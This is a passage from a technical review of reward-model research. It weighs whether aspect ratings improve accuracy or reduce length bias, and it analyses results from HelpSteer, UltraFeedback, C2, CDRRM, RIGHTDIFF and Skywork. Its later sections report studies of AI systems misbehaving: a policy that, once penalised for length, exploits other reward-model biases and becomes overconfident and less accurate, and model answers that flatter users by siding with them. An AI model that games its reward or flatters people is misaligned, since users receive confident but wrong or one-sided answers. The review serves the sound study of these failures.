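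Some of the scores probably reflect guessing. Five reward models of different sizes all scored exactly 90.9 percent on complexity, the score they would get if their classifiers gave every answer the more common label. Two of the five also tied for the best score on correctness, at 74.5 percent, but on the harder three-label version they scored 27.2 and 28.2 percent, worse than picking a label at random.

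A reward model's MRMBench scores predict how well a policy trained with it performs. The researchers trained ten reward models on between 50,000 and 400,000 comparisons and used each to train a policy. For each of the six qualities, the reward model's score correlated above 0.8 with the policy's win rate. But reward models trained on more data may have improved on all six qualities together, so this doesn't show that they judge the qualities independently.

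The labels also limit the test, because correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.85 in HelpSteer, so a classifier can do well on correctness by detecting helpfulness. A stricter test would use only answers for which the two ratings differ, such as a well-organised guide with a false step or a true statement that doesn't answer the question.

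## Whether aspect ratings make reward models more accurate

A reward model that distinguishes correctness from clarity won't necessarily pick the better answer more often. The cleanest test would be to give the same answers to two similar groups of judges, have one group rate the aspects and the other judge overall quality with equal care, and train identical models on the two sets of labels. Each published comparison departs from this design in some way, and most of the gaps they report are small enough that these departures could account for them.

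### GPT-4's aspect scores against its overall scores

Since UltraFeedback contains both kinds of score for the same answers, Cui and colleagues could train on either. They turned LLaMA2-13B, a language model from Meta, into a reward model called UltraRM, using the average of the four aspect scores to decide which answer in a pair was better. Then they trained another version with GPT-4's overall scores in place of the averages. Both versions also learned from the same three sets of human comparisons. The researchers tested how often each version predicted people's choices:

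| Test set | Averaged aspect scores | Overall scores |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness data | 71.0 | 71.0 |
| OpenAI's summaries | 74.0 | 73.0 |
| Stanford's SHP | 73.7 | 73.6 |
| OpenAI's WebGPT | 65.2 | 62.0 |
| Average | 71.0 | 69.9 |

WebGPT accounts for about three quarters of the total gap. It is also the fairest of the four tests, because both versions were trained on human comparisons from the other three datasets. A version trained only on UltraFeedback's aspect scores, which GPT-4 assigned, reached 65.1 on WebGPT, so the human comparisons added almost nothing to accuracy there.

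Cui and colleagues suggest that scoring aspects separately may be more precise, but they acknowledge that showing GPT-4 all four answers together may have made its aspect scores more consistent.

Averaging could also help by itself. The mean of four noisy scores is less noisy than a single score, even if all four measure the same thing. Averaging also produces fewer ties, because four whole-number scores from 1 to 5 can have 17 different averages, while an overall score from 1 to 10 has only ten values. A useful control would be to show GPT-4 all four answers, ask for four separate overall scores for each, and average those. If the resulting model also reached 65 percent on WebGPT, the aspects would not have been the reason.

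### Five human ratings against one

The HelpSteer2-Preference experiments avoid the problem of different viewing conditions, since the same annotators rated and compared the same answers. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on each kind of label and tested the results on RewardBench:

| Labels used in training | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
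| Helpfulness and four aspect ratings | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness rating only | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ignoring strength | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, requiring a lead of $m$ points | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 92.7 |

Adding the four aspects to the helpfulness rating lowered the RewardBench score by 0.6 points, equivalent to about 18 of the benchmark's 2,985 prompts. The choice of loss for the comparisons made twice as much difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels doesn't matter much, as long as training uses all the information in them, including the strength of each preference. They also point out that a model with one output doesn't need weights to combine outputs and has no conflicting objectives to learn.

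The model with all five ratings did best on difficult chat, where both answers are fairly good and the differences are subtle. It beat the helpfulness-only model there by just 1.3 points, although one might expect aspect ratings to help with such comparisons, and it trailed that model by more than 1.3 points on ordinary chat.

Some features of the data made it hard to detect a benefit from the aspect ratings. Helpfulness and correctness correlate at 0.94 in HelpSteer2, so the extra ratings added little information. The overall labels also weren't independent of the aspects, because annotators gave all five ratings before they compared the two answers. Hosking and colleagues found that people give more weight to errors after searching for them, so rating the aspects may have improved the overall judgments. If so, the helpfulness-only model and the comparison models also benefited from the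 aspect ratings, even though they weren't trained on those ratings. A cleaner test would need a separate group of annotators who judged only overall quality.

The comparison models were also at a disadvantage because their training data left out pairs with no clear winner. A regression model can learn from such pairs because both answers have ratings.

The models trained on written reasons scored lower overall than those trained on the choice alone. The gap was largest on mathematics and code, where they scored 84.9 against 90.9, but they scored higher on difficult chat, at 82.2 against 80.0. Wang and colleagues note that their annotators worked on general conversation, which most resembles difficult chat, so their explanations may not have applied as well to specialised subjects.

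### Faults are easier to predict than preferences

Wu and colleagues report a much larger gap in favour of aspects. They trained four small reward models, one for each kind of fault and one for overall preference, and checked each against people's labels:

| Reward model | What it judges | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance | each part of a sentence | 69.6 | about 52 |
| Factual error | each sentence | 77.8 | about 58 |
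| Missing information | which of two answers is more complete | 70.9 | 50 |
| Overall preference | which of two answers is better | 57.2 | 50 |

(The guessing rates for irrelevance and factual error are estimates from other figures that Wu and colleagues published.)

The completeness and preference models both compare two answers, but the completeness model is 13.7 points more accurate. Wu and colleagues see this as support for their view that overall judgments are more ambiguous and subjective. But each model's accuracy is measured against its own labels. The completeness labels follow a consistent rule, while the preference labels came from people weighing every fault they could find. If people's choices match their own considered view only 75 percent of the time, even a perfect model of that view can't score above 75 percent.

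The comparison therefore shows that completeness is easier to predict, but not that it is a better guide to quality. For example, a model that counted words would always identify the longer answer, which might not be the better one. To compare the two approaches fairly, Wu and colleagues could have added the three fault models' scores and measured how often the total predicted which answer workers preferred. A result well above 57.2 percent would have been strong evidence for aspect ratings.

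Annotators compared the finished policies on 200 test questions. They preferred the policy trained with the three fault models on 61 questions and the policy trained on preferences on 49, and called the rest ties. If the two policies were equally good, a gap this large would appear by chance more than a quarter of the time, so this is only weak evidence that people liked the fault-model policy better overall. The evidence that it gave more complete answers is stronger, at 39 wins to 19.

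### Aspects or more frequent rewards?

Even the gain in completeness may not come from scoring different faults separately, because Wu and colleagues' method also gives rewards during the answer instead of one at the end.

Their toxicity experiment isolates the effect of reward timing because it involved a single quality. Rewarding each sentence made GPT-2's text less toxic than a single reward did and kept it more fluent. The researchers measured fluency by perplexity, which is how poorly a larger language model predicts the text, so lower values are better. The original GPT-2 scored 9.58, the version with sentence rewards 9.77, and the version with a single reward 11.75. Toxicity also fell faster during training with sentence rewards.

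To see what the aspects add, someone has to keep the sentence scores and vary the number of qualities. Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *2D-DPO*, did this with a method that needs no separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the policy itself. It treats an answer's reward as the change in how likely the policy is to write it, compared with the starting model:

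$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}$$

Li and colleagues split the HelpSteer2 answers into sentences and had GPT-4o score every sentence from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity, using a separate prompt for each aspect. A weighted sum of these scores then multiplies the sentence's reward. For sentence $k$, with a score $s_{kj}$ and a weight $W_j$ for each aspect $j$, the reward is

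$$r_k=\beta\Big(\sum_j W_j s_{kj}\Big)\log\frac{\pi(y_k)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_k)}$$

where each sentence's probability also depends on the text before it. Suppose a sentence scores 4 on everything except completeness, where it scores 1. Before any rescaling, its multiplier is 4 if only helpfulness counts and 3.4 if all five aspects count equally. Training then pairs the highest-scoring sentences of the preferred answer with the lowest-scoring sentences of the other.

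The researchers trained one version on the helpfulness scores alone and another on all five aspects. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4 Turbo, judged the resulting policies on three tests of open-ended answers. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval report win rates in percent, and MT-Bench gives a mark out of 10:

| Policy and test | Ordinary DPO | Sentence scores, helpfulness | Sentence scores, five aspects |
|---|---|---|---|
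| Qwen2-7B, Arena-Hard | 29.4 | 29.8 | 30.3 |
| Qwen2-7B, AlpacaEval (adjusted for length) | 29.1 | 31.1 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2-7B, MT-Bench | 7.28 | 7.31 | 7.43 |
| Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | 25.9 | 26.7 | 27.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval (adjusted for length) | 31.7 | 31.8 | 32.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, MT-Bench | 7.20 | 7.34 | 7.44 |

Scoring five aspects beat scoring helpfulness alone in every row, but on the two win-rate tests the gain is only 0.3 to 0.5 points, and the Arena-Hard figures have margins of error of about 2 points either way. The agreement across rows is weaker evidence than it looks, since it comes from only two pairs of policies and one judge. Five scores per sentence also average out more of GPT-4o's inconsistency than one does, as with UltraFeedback. At best, the aspects added a little to sentence-by-sentence scoring. These results are also for policies, and a reward model's accuracy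 could change by a different amount.

### Reward models that write their own criteria

In much of the research from 2026, reward models are trained on overall comparisons instead of aspect ratings, but write a rubric before they judge. These experiments test whether considering separate criteria leads to better verdicts, but they can't show whether aspect ratings make better training labels.

Aspect ratings don't always make reward models more accurate. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) first trained two language models, Tulu3-8B and the stronger Qwen3-8B, on 5,000 UltraFeedback comparisons to reason in writing and then pick one of two answers. Giving the trained Tulu3-8B model rubrics written by Tulu3-8B itself lowered its average accuracy on four benchmarks from 55.0 to 52.8. For Qwen3-8B, self-written rubrics raised the average from 74.7 to 75.6.

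The quality of the rubric mattered much more. Kawabata and Sugawara had GPT-5 grade each rubric for 300 hard pairs on how well it fitted the prompt and separated the preferred answer from the rejected one. The Qwen judge was right 61.0 percent of the time without a rubric, 74.7 percent with a good one and 49.3 percent with a bad one. Because the grades depended partly on how well the rubrics separated those same answers, 74.7 percent is closer to a ceiling than to the accuracy a developer could expect on new prompts.

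Their method, C2, learns to tell good rubrics from bad ones without anyone having to label them. It measures how much each rubric moves the judge towards the answer people preferred, using the margin

$$m=\log P(\text{preferred answer})-\log P(\text{other answer})$$

In the gas example, suppose the judge initially gives the short, correct answer a 60 percent chance of being better, so the margin $m$ is 0.41. A rubric based on whether the answer names argon might raise the chance to 90 percent, a margin of 2.20. One based on whether the answer gives percentages might lower it to 30 percent, a margin of −0.85. C2 counts a rubric as helpful if the resulting verdict is right and the margin rises, and as misleading if the verdict is wrong and the margin falls. A rubric that lowered the chance to 55 percent would be neither, because the margin would fall but the verdict would still be right.

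For each comparison, the researchers sampled 16 rubrics and kept the most helpful and the most misleading. They trained one model to write rubrics like the helpful ones, and trained the judge to choose an answer and to flag misleading rubrics. If the judge flags the rubric it received, it starts again without it.

With Qwen3-8B, C2 averaged 78.5 percent, compared with 74.7 for the judge trained without rubrics on the same comparisons. C2 uses about 2.5 times as much computation, but it stayed about 2 points ahead on RewardBench when the ordinary judge used the same amount by taking a majority vote over several attempts. This is some of the best evidence that separate criteria help, because every label came from the same 5,000 overall choices. However, the C2 judge trained on nearly three times as many examples made from those choices. None of Kawabata and Sugawara's three ablations tests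 the fully trained judge without a rubric, so some of the gain could come from the extra training.

*CDRRM* reports a larger improvement. A model with 235 billion parameters analyzed 3,000 comparisons, quoting each answer to show where it succeeded or failed, and condensed the differences into a short rubric. A model based on Qwen3-8B then learned to write similar rubrics. In one example, a user wants an executive summary of a website, and the longer answer stops mid-sentence. Without a rubric, Qwen3-8B preferred the longer answer for its detail, but it chose the short, complete summary when the rubric required a finished answer.

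Averaged over three benchmarks, Qwen3-8B scored 76.4 without a rubric, 79.0 with rubrics learned from a simpler one-step method, and 85.8 with CDRRM's rubrics. The difference between the last two scores suggests that choosing the right criteria matters more than simply having some. In a separate test on an existing rubric dataset, where most examples had at least seven criteria, removing up to three changed accuracy by less than half a point.

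The 76.4 baseline may be too low, though. CDRRM's no-rubric judge scored 79.7 on RewardBench, while Kawabata and Sugawara got 89.1 from Qwen3-8B before any reward training. The two teams may have prompted the model differently. CDRRM's gain over the higher baseline is only 1.3 points on RewardBench, down from 10.7, and 6.0 points on RM-Bench, which tests whether style skews a judge's decisions, down from 11.4. The rubric writer also learned from a much larger model, so some of its advantage may come from that model's knowledge rather than from splitting a judgment into parts.

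### Rewarding the right reasons

A judge can also write a sensible rubric and still pick an answer because it is longer. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this by rewarding a judge for its reasons as well as its verdict. The judge lists the differences between two answers, marks each as material or immaterial, turns the material ones into criteria, checks both answers against each one, and then chooses. In the gas example, naming the third gas is a material difference, while the extra length is immaterial unless the user asked for detail.

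A larger model prepared a reference list of $K$ material differences and criteria for each training pair. During reinforcement learning, another AI model matched the judge's points to the reference points and gave each match a score $s$ from 0 to 1. The reward is

$$R=\mathbb{1}[\text{correct verdict}]\times\frac{1}{K}\sum_{\text{matches}} s$$

The first factor is 1 if the judge picks the answer people preferred and 0 otherwise. Suppose the only reference point is that argon is the third gas. A judge scores 1 if it picks the short answer for naming argon, and 0 if it picks that answer for being short or picks the long answer. Each of the judge's points can match only one reference point, and only its first $K$ points count, because otherwise it could list every difference it found to get more matches. When Chen and colleagues removed the $K$-point limit, the average list grew from 3.3 differences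 to 8.1.

They also trained a version with the same data but no reward for reasons:

| Version of the Qwen3-8B judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Right verdict without the reference reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5% |
| Rewarded for verdicts only | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6% |
| Rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1% |

Rewarding only the verdict raised the RewardBench score but nearly doubled the share of correct verdicts that lacked the reference reasons. This problem showed up as lower accuracy only on RM-Bench, where style can point to the wrong answer. Rewarding reasons raised the score by 4.3 points on RM-Bench and 0.7 points on RewardBench.

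Wang and colleagues' experiment with written explanations used reasons differently, which may explain why its result seems to contradict this one. They trained a model to imitate free-form comments that people wrote on fewer than 7,000 pairs. Chen and colleagues first trained theirs on 50,000 structured examples, then rewarded it for finding particular differences in 5,000 more. The reference reasons came from an AI model, so the last column of the table measures agreement with that model's explanation of why an answer was better.

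### Rubrics against 26 million comparisons

Chen and colleagues describe their judge as better than all open-source reward models, but their results table leaves out the models in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, as does CDRRM's. These models have no aspect scores and write no rubrics. They return a single number and learned it from 26 million comparisons using the Bradley–Terry loss. One of them starts from Qwen3-8B, as the rubric models do:

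| Model | Labelled material for reward training | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, tested by Kawabata and Sugawara | none | 89.1 | 69.7 | 80.1 |
| C2 (Qwen3-8B) | 5,000 comparisons | 91.8 | 71.0 | 87.8 |
| CDRRM (Qwen3-8B) | 6,000 comparisons with rubrics or reasons | 92.0 | not given | 85.8 |
| RIGHTDIFF (Qwen3-8B) | 55,000 comparisons, with AI-written reasons | 86.1 | not given | 76.1 |
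| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3-8B) | 26 million comparisons | 93.7 | 78.2 | 82.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 26 million comparisons | 96.4 | 84.1 | 92.8 |

Among the Qwen models, Skywork leads on RewardBench and RewardBench 2, while C2 and CDRRM lead on RM-Bench. CDRRM's advantage is largest on RM-Bench's hardest pairs, in which the worse answer has the more impressive style. It scored 81.0 on these pairs, while Skywork's Qwen model scored 70.1. Writing out criteria seems to help most when the worse answer looks better at first. But the Skywork model built on Llama scored 86.5 on the same pairs without a rubric, so a single-score model can also learn not to favor the more impressive style.

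The RewardBench 2 figures aren't strictly comparable, because Kawabata and Sugawara left out the category of prompts with several equally good answers. Skywork's Qwen model averages about 79 without that category, so it still leads C2. The setups also differ, which makes the table a poor guide to small gaps. RIGHTDIFF's scores are lower than Kawabata and Sugawara's scores for Qwen3-8B with no reward training, probably more because the teams ran the model differently than because training harmed it.

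C2 came within 2 points of Skywork on RewardBench using about one five-thousandth as many comparisons, so criteria may substitute well for data when labels are scarce. But C2 has to write a rubric and its reasoning for every judgment, while a Skywork model scores an answer in one quick pass. C2 also compares answers instead of scoring them individually, so to train a policy, Kawabata and Sugawara ran small tournaments among eight answers to each prompt.

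The number of comparisons alone doesn't explain Skywork's results either. Adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to an early version brought no improvement over the model the researchers started with. About 290,000 carefully checked comparisons were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The checking relied partly on aspects, because the judges had notes listing desirable qualities for each prompt.

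LMUnit, a 72-billion-parameter model that judges answers against written criteria, scored 82.1 overall on RewardBench 2, compared with 84.1 for Skywork's Llama model. LMUnit was better on factual accuracy (87.2 against 84.6) and on prompts with several good answers (90.1 against 81.2). Surprisingly, it was much worse on following precise instructions (54.4 against 66.2), where a checklist should be most useful.

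### Whether the benchmarks favour overall labels

Many of these tests count a reward model as right when it agrees with somebody's overall choice. This could favour models trained on overall choices, similar to what Bansal and colleagues found when they compared policies. The UltraFeedback result is more convincing because the averaged aspect scores did slightly better even though all four test sets consist of people's overall judgments.

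Who labelled the test pairs can matter more than the format of the ratings. In RewardBench, people labelled some of the difficult chat pairs and GPT-4 labelled others. Wang and colleagues compared their best model with an earlier Skywork model whose training data included GPT-4's judgments. The two scored within 2.2 points of each other on the pairs labelled by people, but the Skywork model led by 10.8 to 19.2 points on those labelled by GPT-4. Sharing a labeller with the test seems to have made a far larger difference than the 0.6 points between one helpfulness rating and five ratings.

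RewardBench also doesn't distinguish well between good reward models. The Skywork researchers tested 31 open models and found that those scoring over 90 on RewardBench didn't reliably do better on newer benchmarks than those scoring about 80. Small differences between scores around 92 or 93, like those in the HelpSteer2-Preference experiments, are therefore weak evidence about which labels to collect.

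Skywork's high scores don't seem to come from the benchmarks' reliance on overall choices, because its lead grows on questions with checkable answers. PPE, another benchmark, has one part based on people's preferences and another based on whether answers are correct. ArmoRM, which combines aspect scores, got 60.6 on both, while Skywork's Llama model got 77.3 on preferences and 83.4 on correctness. This shows that a model trained only on overall choices can become very good at recognising correct answers. It isn't a fair test of aspect ratings against overall labels, though, because ArmoRM is older and learned from far fewer comparisons.

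## Whether aspect ratings reduce length bias

Wang and colleagues built HelpSteer largely to counter length bias. In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues expect aspect ratings to help because a model that has to predict verbosity as well as helpfulness can learn to tell wordiness from quality.

Aspect ratings could plausibly reduce length bias, but the training doesn't enforce this. The reward model computes every score from the same list of numbers, with separate weights for each score. The squared error on helpfulness is the same whether or not the model also predicts verbosity, so predicting verbosity adds no penalty for giving long answers high helpfulness scores. Learning to predict verbosity may even make it easier for the helpfulness score to depend on wordiness.

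A direct test would train one reward model on aspect ratings and another on comparisons of the same answers, then measure how much each rewards extra length when the content stays the same. HelpSteer's experiments don't do this, because the rival models learned from datasets with different answers and annotators. HelpSteer2-Preference has both kinds of label for the same answers, but Wang and colleagues used it to compare accuracy on RewardBench, and two models with the same accuracy can differ in how much they reward length.

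### What the correlations show

The published correlations are often the first evidence people reach for:

| | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of verbosity score with helpfulness | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Correlation of length in characters with helpfulness | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Average verbosity score (0 to 4) | 1.53 | 2.00 |
| Average length in characters | 497 | 1,493 |

Wang and colleagues take the drop to mean that verbosity influenced HelpSteer2's annotators less, but annotators with the same attitude to length could have produced both sets of figures. The average answer also grew from 497 to 1,493 characters. Among short answers, a longer one may well contain something the others left out, but extra text may add less when answers are already long.

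In either case, the correlations describe the labels. A reward model's scores can depend on length more heavily than its labels do, as seems to have happened in Singhal and colleagues' experiment.

The correlations also mix answers to different prompts, while a policy learns from differences between answers to the same prompt. Suppose an easy question has answers of 50 and 100 words, with helpfulness scores of 3 and 4, and a hard one has answers of 250 and 300 words, with scores of 2 and 4. Across all four answers, length and helpfulness have a correlation of −0.07. But the longer answer to each question scored higher, so training on these scores would favor longer answers. A similar pattern could exist in a whole dataset with a correlation of 0.06.

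### Answer length after training

HelpSteer's policy wrote answers averaging 1,193 characters, compared with 604 for the model trained without aspect labels. This doesn't count against the claim that aspect ratings reduce length bias, because Wang and colleagues asked for long answers. They used SteerLM, which labels each training answer with its aspect scores and teaches the policy to write answers that match requested scores. When they tested the policy, they requested the maximum of 4 for all five HelpSteer scores, including verbosity. When they left verbosity out of the training labels, the average fell to 1,022 characters.

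The HelpSteer2 policies are more informative, because some of them learned from a reward that ignored verbosity. It was a weighted sum of three scores:

$$r = 0.65\,s_{\text{helpfulness}} + 0.8\,s_{\text{correctness}} + 0.45\,s_{\text{coherence}}$$

With this reward and PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, average length barely changed. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the reward came from overall helpfulness ratings and overall comparisons, and the results varied far more:

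| Data or reward used to train the policy | Algorithm | Characters before | Characters after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three aspect scores (HelpSteer2) | PPO | 1,514 | 1,497 |
| Pairs chosen by helpfulness rating (HelpSteer2) | DPO | 1,514 | 1,532 |
| Comparisons (HelpSteer2-Preference) | DPO | 1,729 | 1,502 |
| Helpfulness ratings and comparisons (HelpSteer2-Preference) | PPO | 1,729 | 1,843 |
| Helpfulness ratings and comparisons (HelpSteer2-Preference) | REINFORCE | 1,729 | 2,200 |

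The first row is consistent with the hope that a reward built from aspects won't encourage padding. But the last two rows use the same reward, and switching from PPO to REINFORCE added 357 characters. The two projects also started from different models and trained them for different amounts of time, so we can't tell from the table how much the labels contributed.

The REINFORCE policy wrote longer answers, and its length-adjusted AlpacaEval score rose from 38.1 to 57.6. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the extra text was useful rather than padding, although the judge was another language model.

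### Subtracting the verbosity score

A more practical use of a separate verbosity score is to subtract it from the other scores. Wang, Xiong and colleagues did this with ArmoRM because most of its scores were highly correlated with verbosity, even though verbosity had its own output. Some of this correlation may have been justified, since fuller answers can be better, but the researchers treated it as a bias and removed it.

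They replaced each score $s$ with

$$s' = s - \lambda v$$

where $v$ is the verbosity score and $\lambda$ is a multiple chosen separately for each aspect. They set $\lambda$ so that the corrected score had no correlation with verbosity on a reference set of answers. For an ordinary correlation $\rho$, this requires

$$\text{Cov}(s-\lambda v,\,v)=\text{Cov}(s,v)-\lambda\,\text{Var}(v)=0, \quad\text{so}\quad \lambda=\rho\,\frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_v}$$

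where $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_v$ are the standard deviations of the two scores. HelpSteer's figures for helpfulness and verbosity give

$$\lambda=\frac{0.2555\times 0.9793}{0.9287}\approx 0.27$$

The correction would subtract about a quarter of a point of helpfulness for each point of verbosity. With HelpSteer2's figures it would subtract only 0.10, so its size depends heavily on the reference data. These multiples are illustrations, since ArmoRM used a rank correlation and UltraFeedback's answers.

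In the gas example, the short, correct answer scores 4 for helpfulness and 0 for verbosity, so its corrected score stays at 4. The long answer with the error scores 2 for helpfulness and 3 for verbosity, so its corrected score falls to 1.19. The short answer was already ahead on helpfulness, and the correction widens its lead.

Correcting for verbosity can also reverse a correct ranking. Suppose someone asks how to prepare for a first job interview. A thorough guide gets 4 for helpfulness and 4 for verbosity, while a few quick tips get 3 and 0. After the correction, the guide scores 2.92 and the tips score 3.00. HelpSteer's guidelines allow the top verbosity score for repetition as well as for "rich and insightful detail", so we can't tell from the score whether the extra words were useful.

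The correction may also penalize wordiness twice. In one example from HelpSteer2's guidelines, the question is whether a paragraph contains religious comments, yes or no. The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness, while a full sentence saying the same thing gets 3, although both get 4 for correctness. The annotator apparently took off a point for the unnecessary words, and subtracting verbosity would take off another 0.54.

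Zero correlation with verbosity is the wrong target if better answers really are longer. Annotators with no length bias could rate longer answers as more helpful only because those answers contain more of what the user needs. Their scores could still have a correlation of 0.26 with verbosity, and the formula would still subtract 0.27 for each point of verbosity. ArmoRM's gate can change the aspect weights for each prompt, but $\lambda$ stays the same even when a user asks for detail.

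HelpSteer2 penalized verbosity when testing its reward models on RewardBench, but left out both the verbosity and complexity scores when training policies. On the benchmark, verbosity had a weight of −0.4 in the 70-billion-parameter reward model and −0.33 in a larger one. Wang and colleagues searched for the weights that worked best, so the penalty seems to have improved accuracy, at least on RewardBench. The same search gave complexity a weight of +0.55 in the 70-billion-parameter model, and part of the verbosity penalty may simply offset this.

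### Corrections that need no aspect labels

A computer can count the words in an answer, so a developer doesn't need annotators to score verbosity before correcting for length. Several methods work with ordinary comparisons:

- *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives a reward model two outputs. Training pushes one to follow length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. The developer then discards the length output and trains the policy on the other.
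- FiMi-RM, the method in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, starts with an ordinary reward model. A small second model learns how reward changes with length, and the developer uses this curve to correct the first model. The curve doesn't have to be a straight line, which helps if the bias levels off once answers are fairly long.
- *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) describes adaptive length-bias mitigation, which tries to avoid correcting too much as well as too little.

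These methods are cheaper than collecting aspect ratings, and they show that length can be separated from quality without those ratings. The advantage of a human verbosity score over a word count is that raters take the prompt into account.

Length bias is hard to remove from a reward model. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the typical reward for answers of each length and subtracts it. When Lamparth and colleagues retested this method on five reward models, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward on AlpacaEval fell from 0.316 to 0.037. This correlation pools answers to different prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter ones, and in three of them this new bias was stronger than the original.

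On a set of school mathematics problems, all five models favoured longer answers after the same correction, and the four strongest did so more than before. When the researchers used each reward model to pick the best of several answers, the correction improved some results and worsened others, lowering mathematical accuracy by 3.6 points for one model.

### When length carries wanted information

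All these methods depend on deciding how much of the reward for length is undeserved. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2025) approaches this by splitting an AI judge's preference into two parts. The first, called desirability, covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. The second is the amount of information in the answer. In controlled experiments, length affected the judges' verdicts by changing the amount of information.

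If that result holds for reward models, a correction that removes every effect of length will also remove credit for useful information. Hu, Song and colleagues suggest comparing answers of similar length instead. This is safer for evaluation, but it doesn't establish how long a policy's answers should be.

Another approach is to change one feature of an answer, such as its length, and ask both people and models which version is better. A model's preference for the longer version may be reasonable if people share it, but is probably a bias if they don't. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* made this kind of comparison, but its overall rate of disagreement between models and people averages over length and four other features, so that rate doesn't measure length bias alone. People can have a length bias too, so their agreement with a model doesn't prove that the longer answer is better.

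A reward for brevity could favour flattery, because telling people they are wrong seems to take more words. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to people who had described a personal conflict online and whom other users had judged to be at fault. After adjusting for differences between models and prompts, they found that answers siding with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others.

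### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

The same researchers then tested the effect of training a policy with a length penalty. They warn of reward bias substitution, in which correcting one bias leads the policy to exploit another. A policy that can no longer earn reward by writing more may instead learn to produce other features that the reward model overvalues.

They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, using one of the Skywork reward models. For every 100 tokens in an answer, they subtracted a fixed number of points from the reward. They tried penalties of 0, 4 and 8 points and ran each version four times, with 600 training steps per run. With no penalty and with the largest one, the averages were:

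| Measure | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model stated in its answers | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The third measure is the chance that the model stated more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means its confidence is uninformative. The penalty made answers 17 percent shorter, as intended, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate, and its stated confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

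Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have thought the penalty had worked. There was also no clear change in how often the model gave in to users, although the other experiment had linked short answers to flattery. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the damage, rather than reinforcement learning alone.

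Lamparth and colleagues think the penalty discourages hedging. Phrases such as "I'm not certain, but" add length, and reward models tend to prefer confident answers anyway. This would explain why confidence rose by 0.04, but it's less clear that it explains why accuracy fell by 0.15. A model that writes less may also leave out facts or reasoning that would have led it to the right answer. The experiment used only one small policy and one reward model.

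### Why a fixed set of test answers can't reveal the harm

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a benchmark, where it scores answers that other models wrote earlier. Lamparth and colleagues prove that developers can't use this check to distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one. They describe four situations in which the reward model, the correction and the test answers are identical, so every possible benchmark score is too. Only the starting policy differs, and that difference makes the correction succeed in one situation and fail in another.

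A simplified version shows how. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's length, confidence and quality, and that these vary along bell curves among the starting policy's answers. Training raises the average of a feature if the reward favours it, or if the reward favours something that tends to occur with it. If length had a weight of $a$ and the developer removes it, the trained policy's average for feature $j$ changes by

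$$\Delta_j=-\frac{a}{\beta}\,\text{Cov}_{\text{start}}(\text{length},\,j)$$

where $\beta$ is the same penalty coefficient as before and the covariance describes the starting policy's own answers. Put every feature on a scale with a standard deviation of 1, so that covariances are correlations, and let $a/\beta$ be 1. Four starting policies could then give these results:

| Length's correlation with confidence | Length's correlation with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
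|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.4 | +0.3 | Better answers, but a new bias |
| −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.4 | −0.3 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

In the third row, the policy's longer answers tend to be better and less confident. Once length no longer earns a reward, the policy writes shorter, worse and more confident answers. The benchmark contains none of this policy's answers, so the benchmark scores are the same as in the first row, where the correction worked. The two rows' scores would match even if the developer knew the true quality of every answer in the benchmark.

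The proof shows that a benchmark can't rule out a failed correction, but not how often corrections fail. It assumes that the test answers come from a source other than the starting policy. In this simplified case, a developer could sample answers from the starting policy, measure the correlations and predict the side effects. Real reward models aren't simple weighted sums, so the prediction could be wrong for them.

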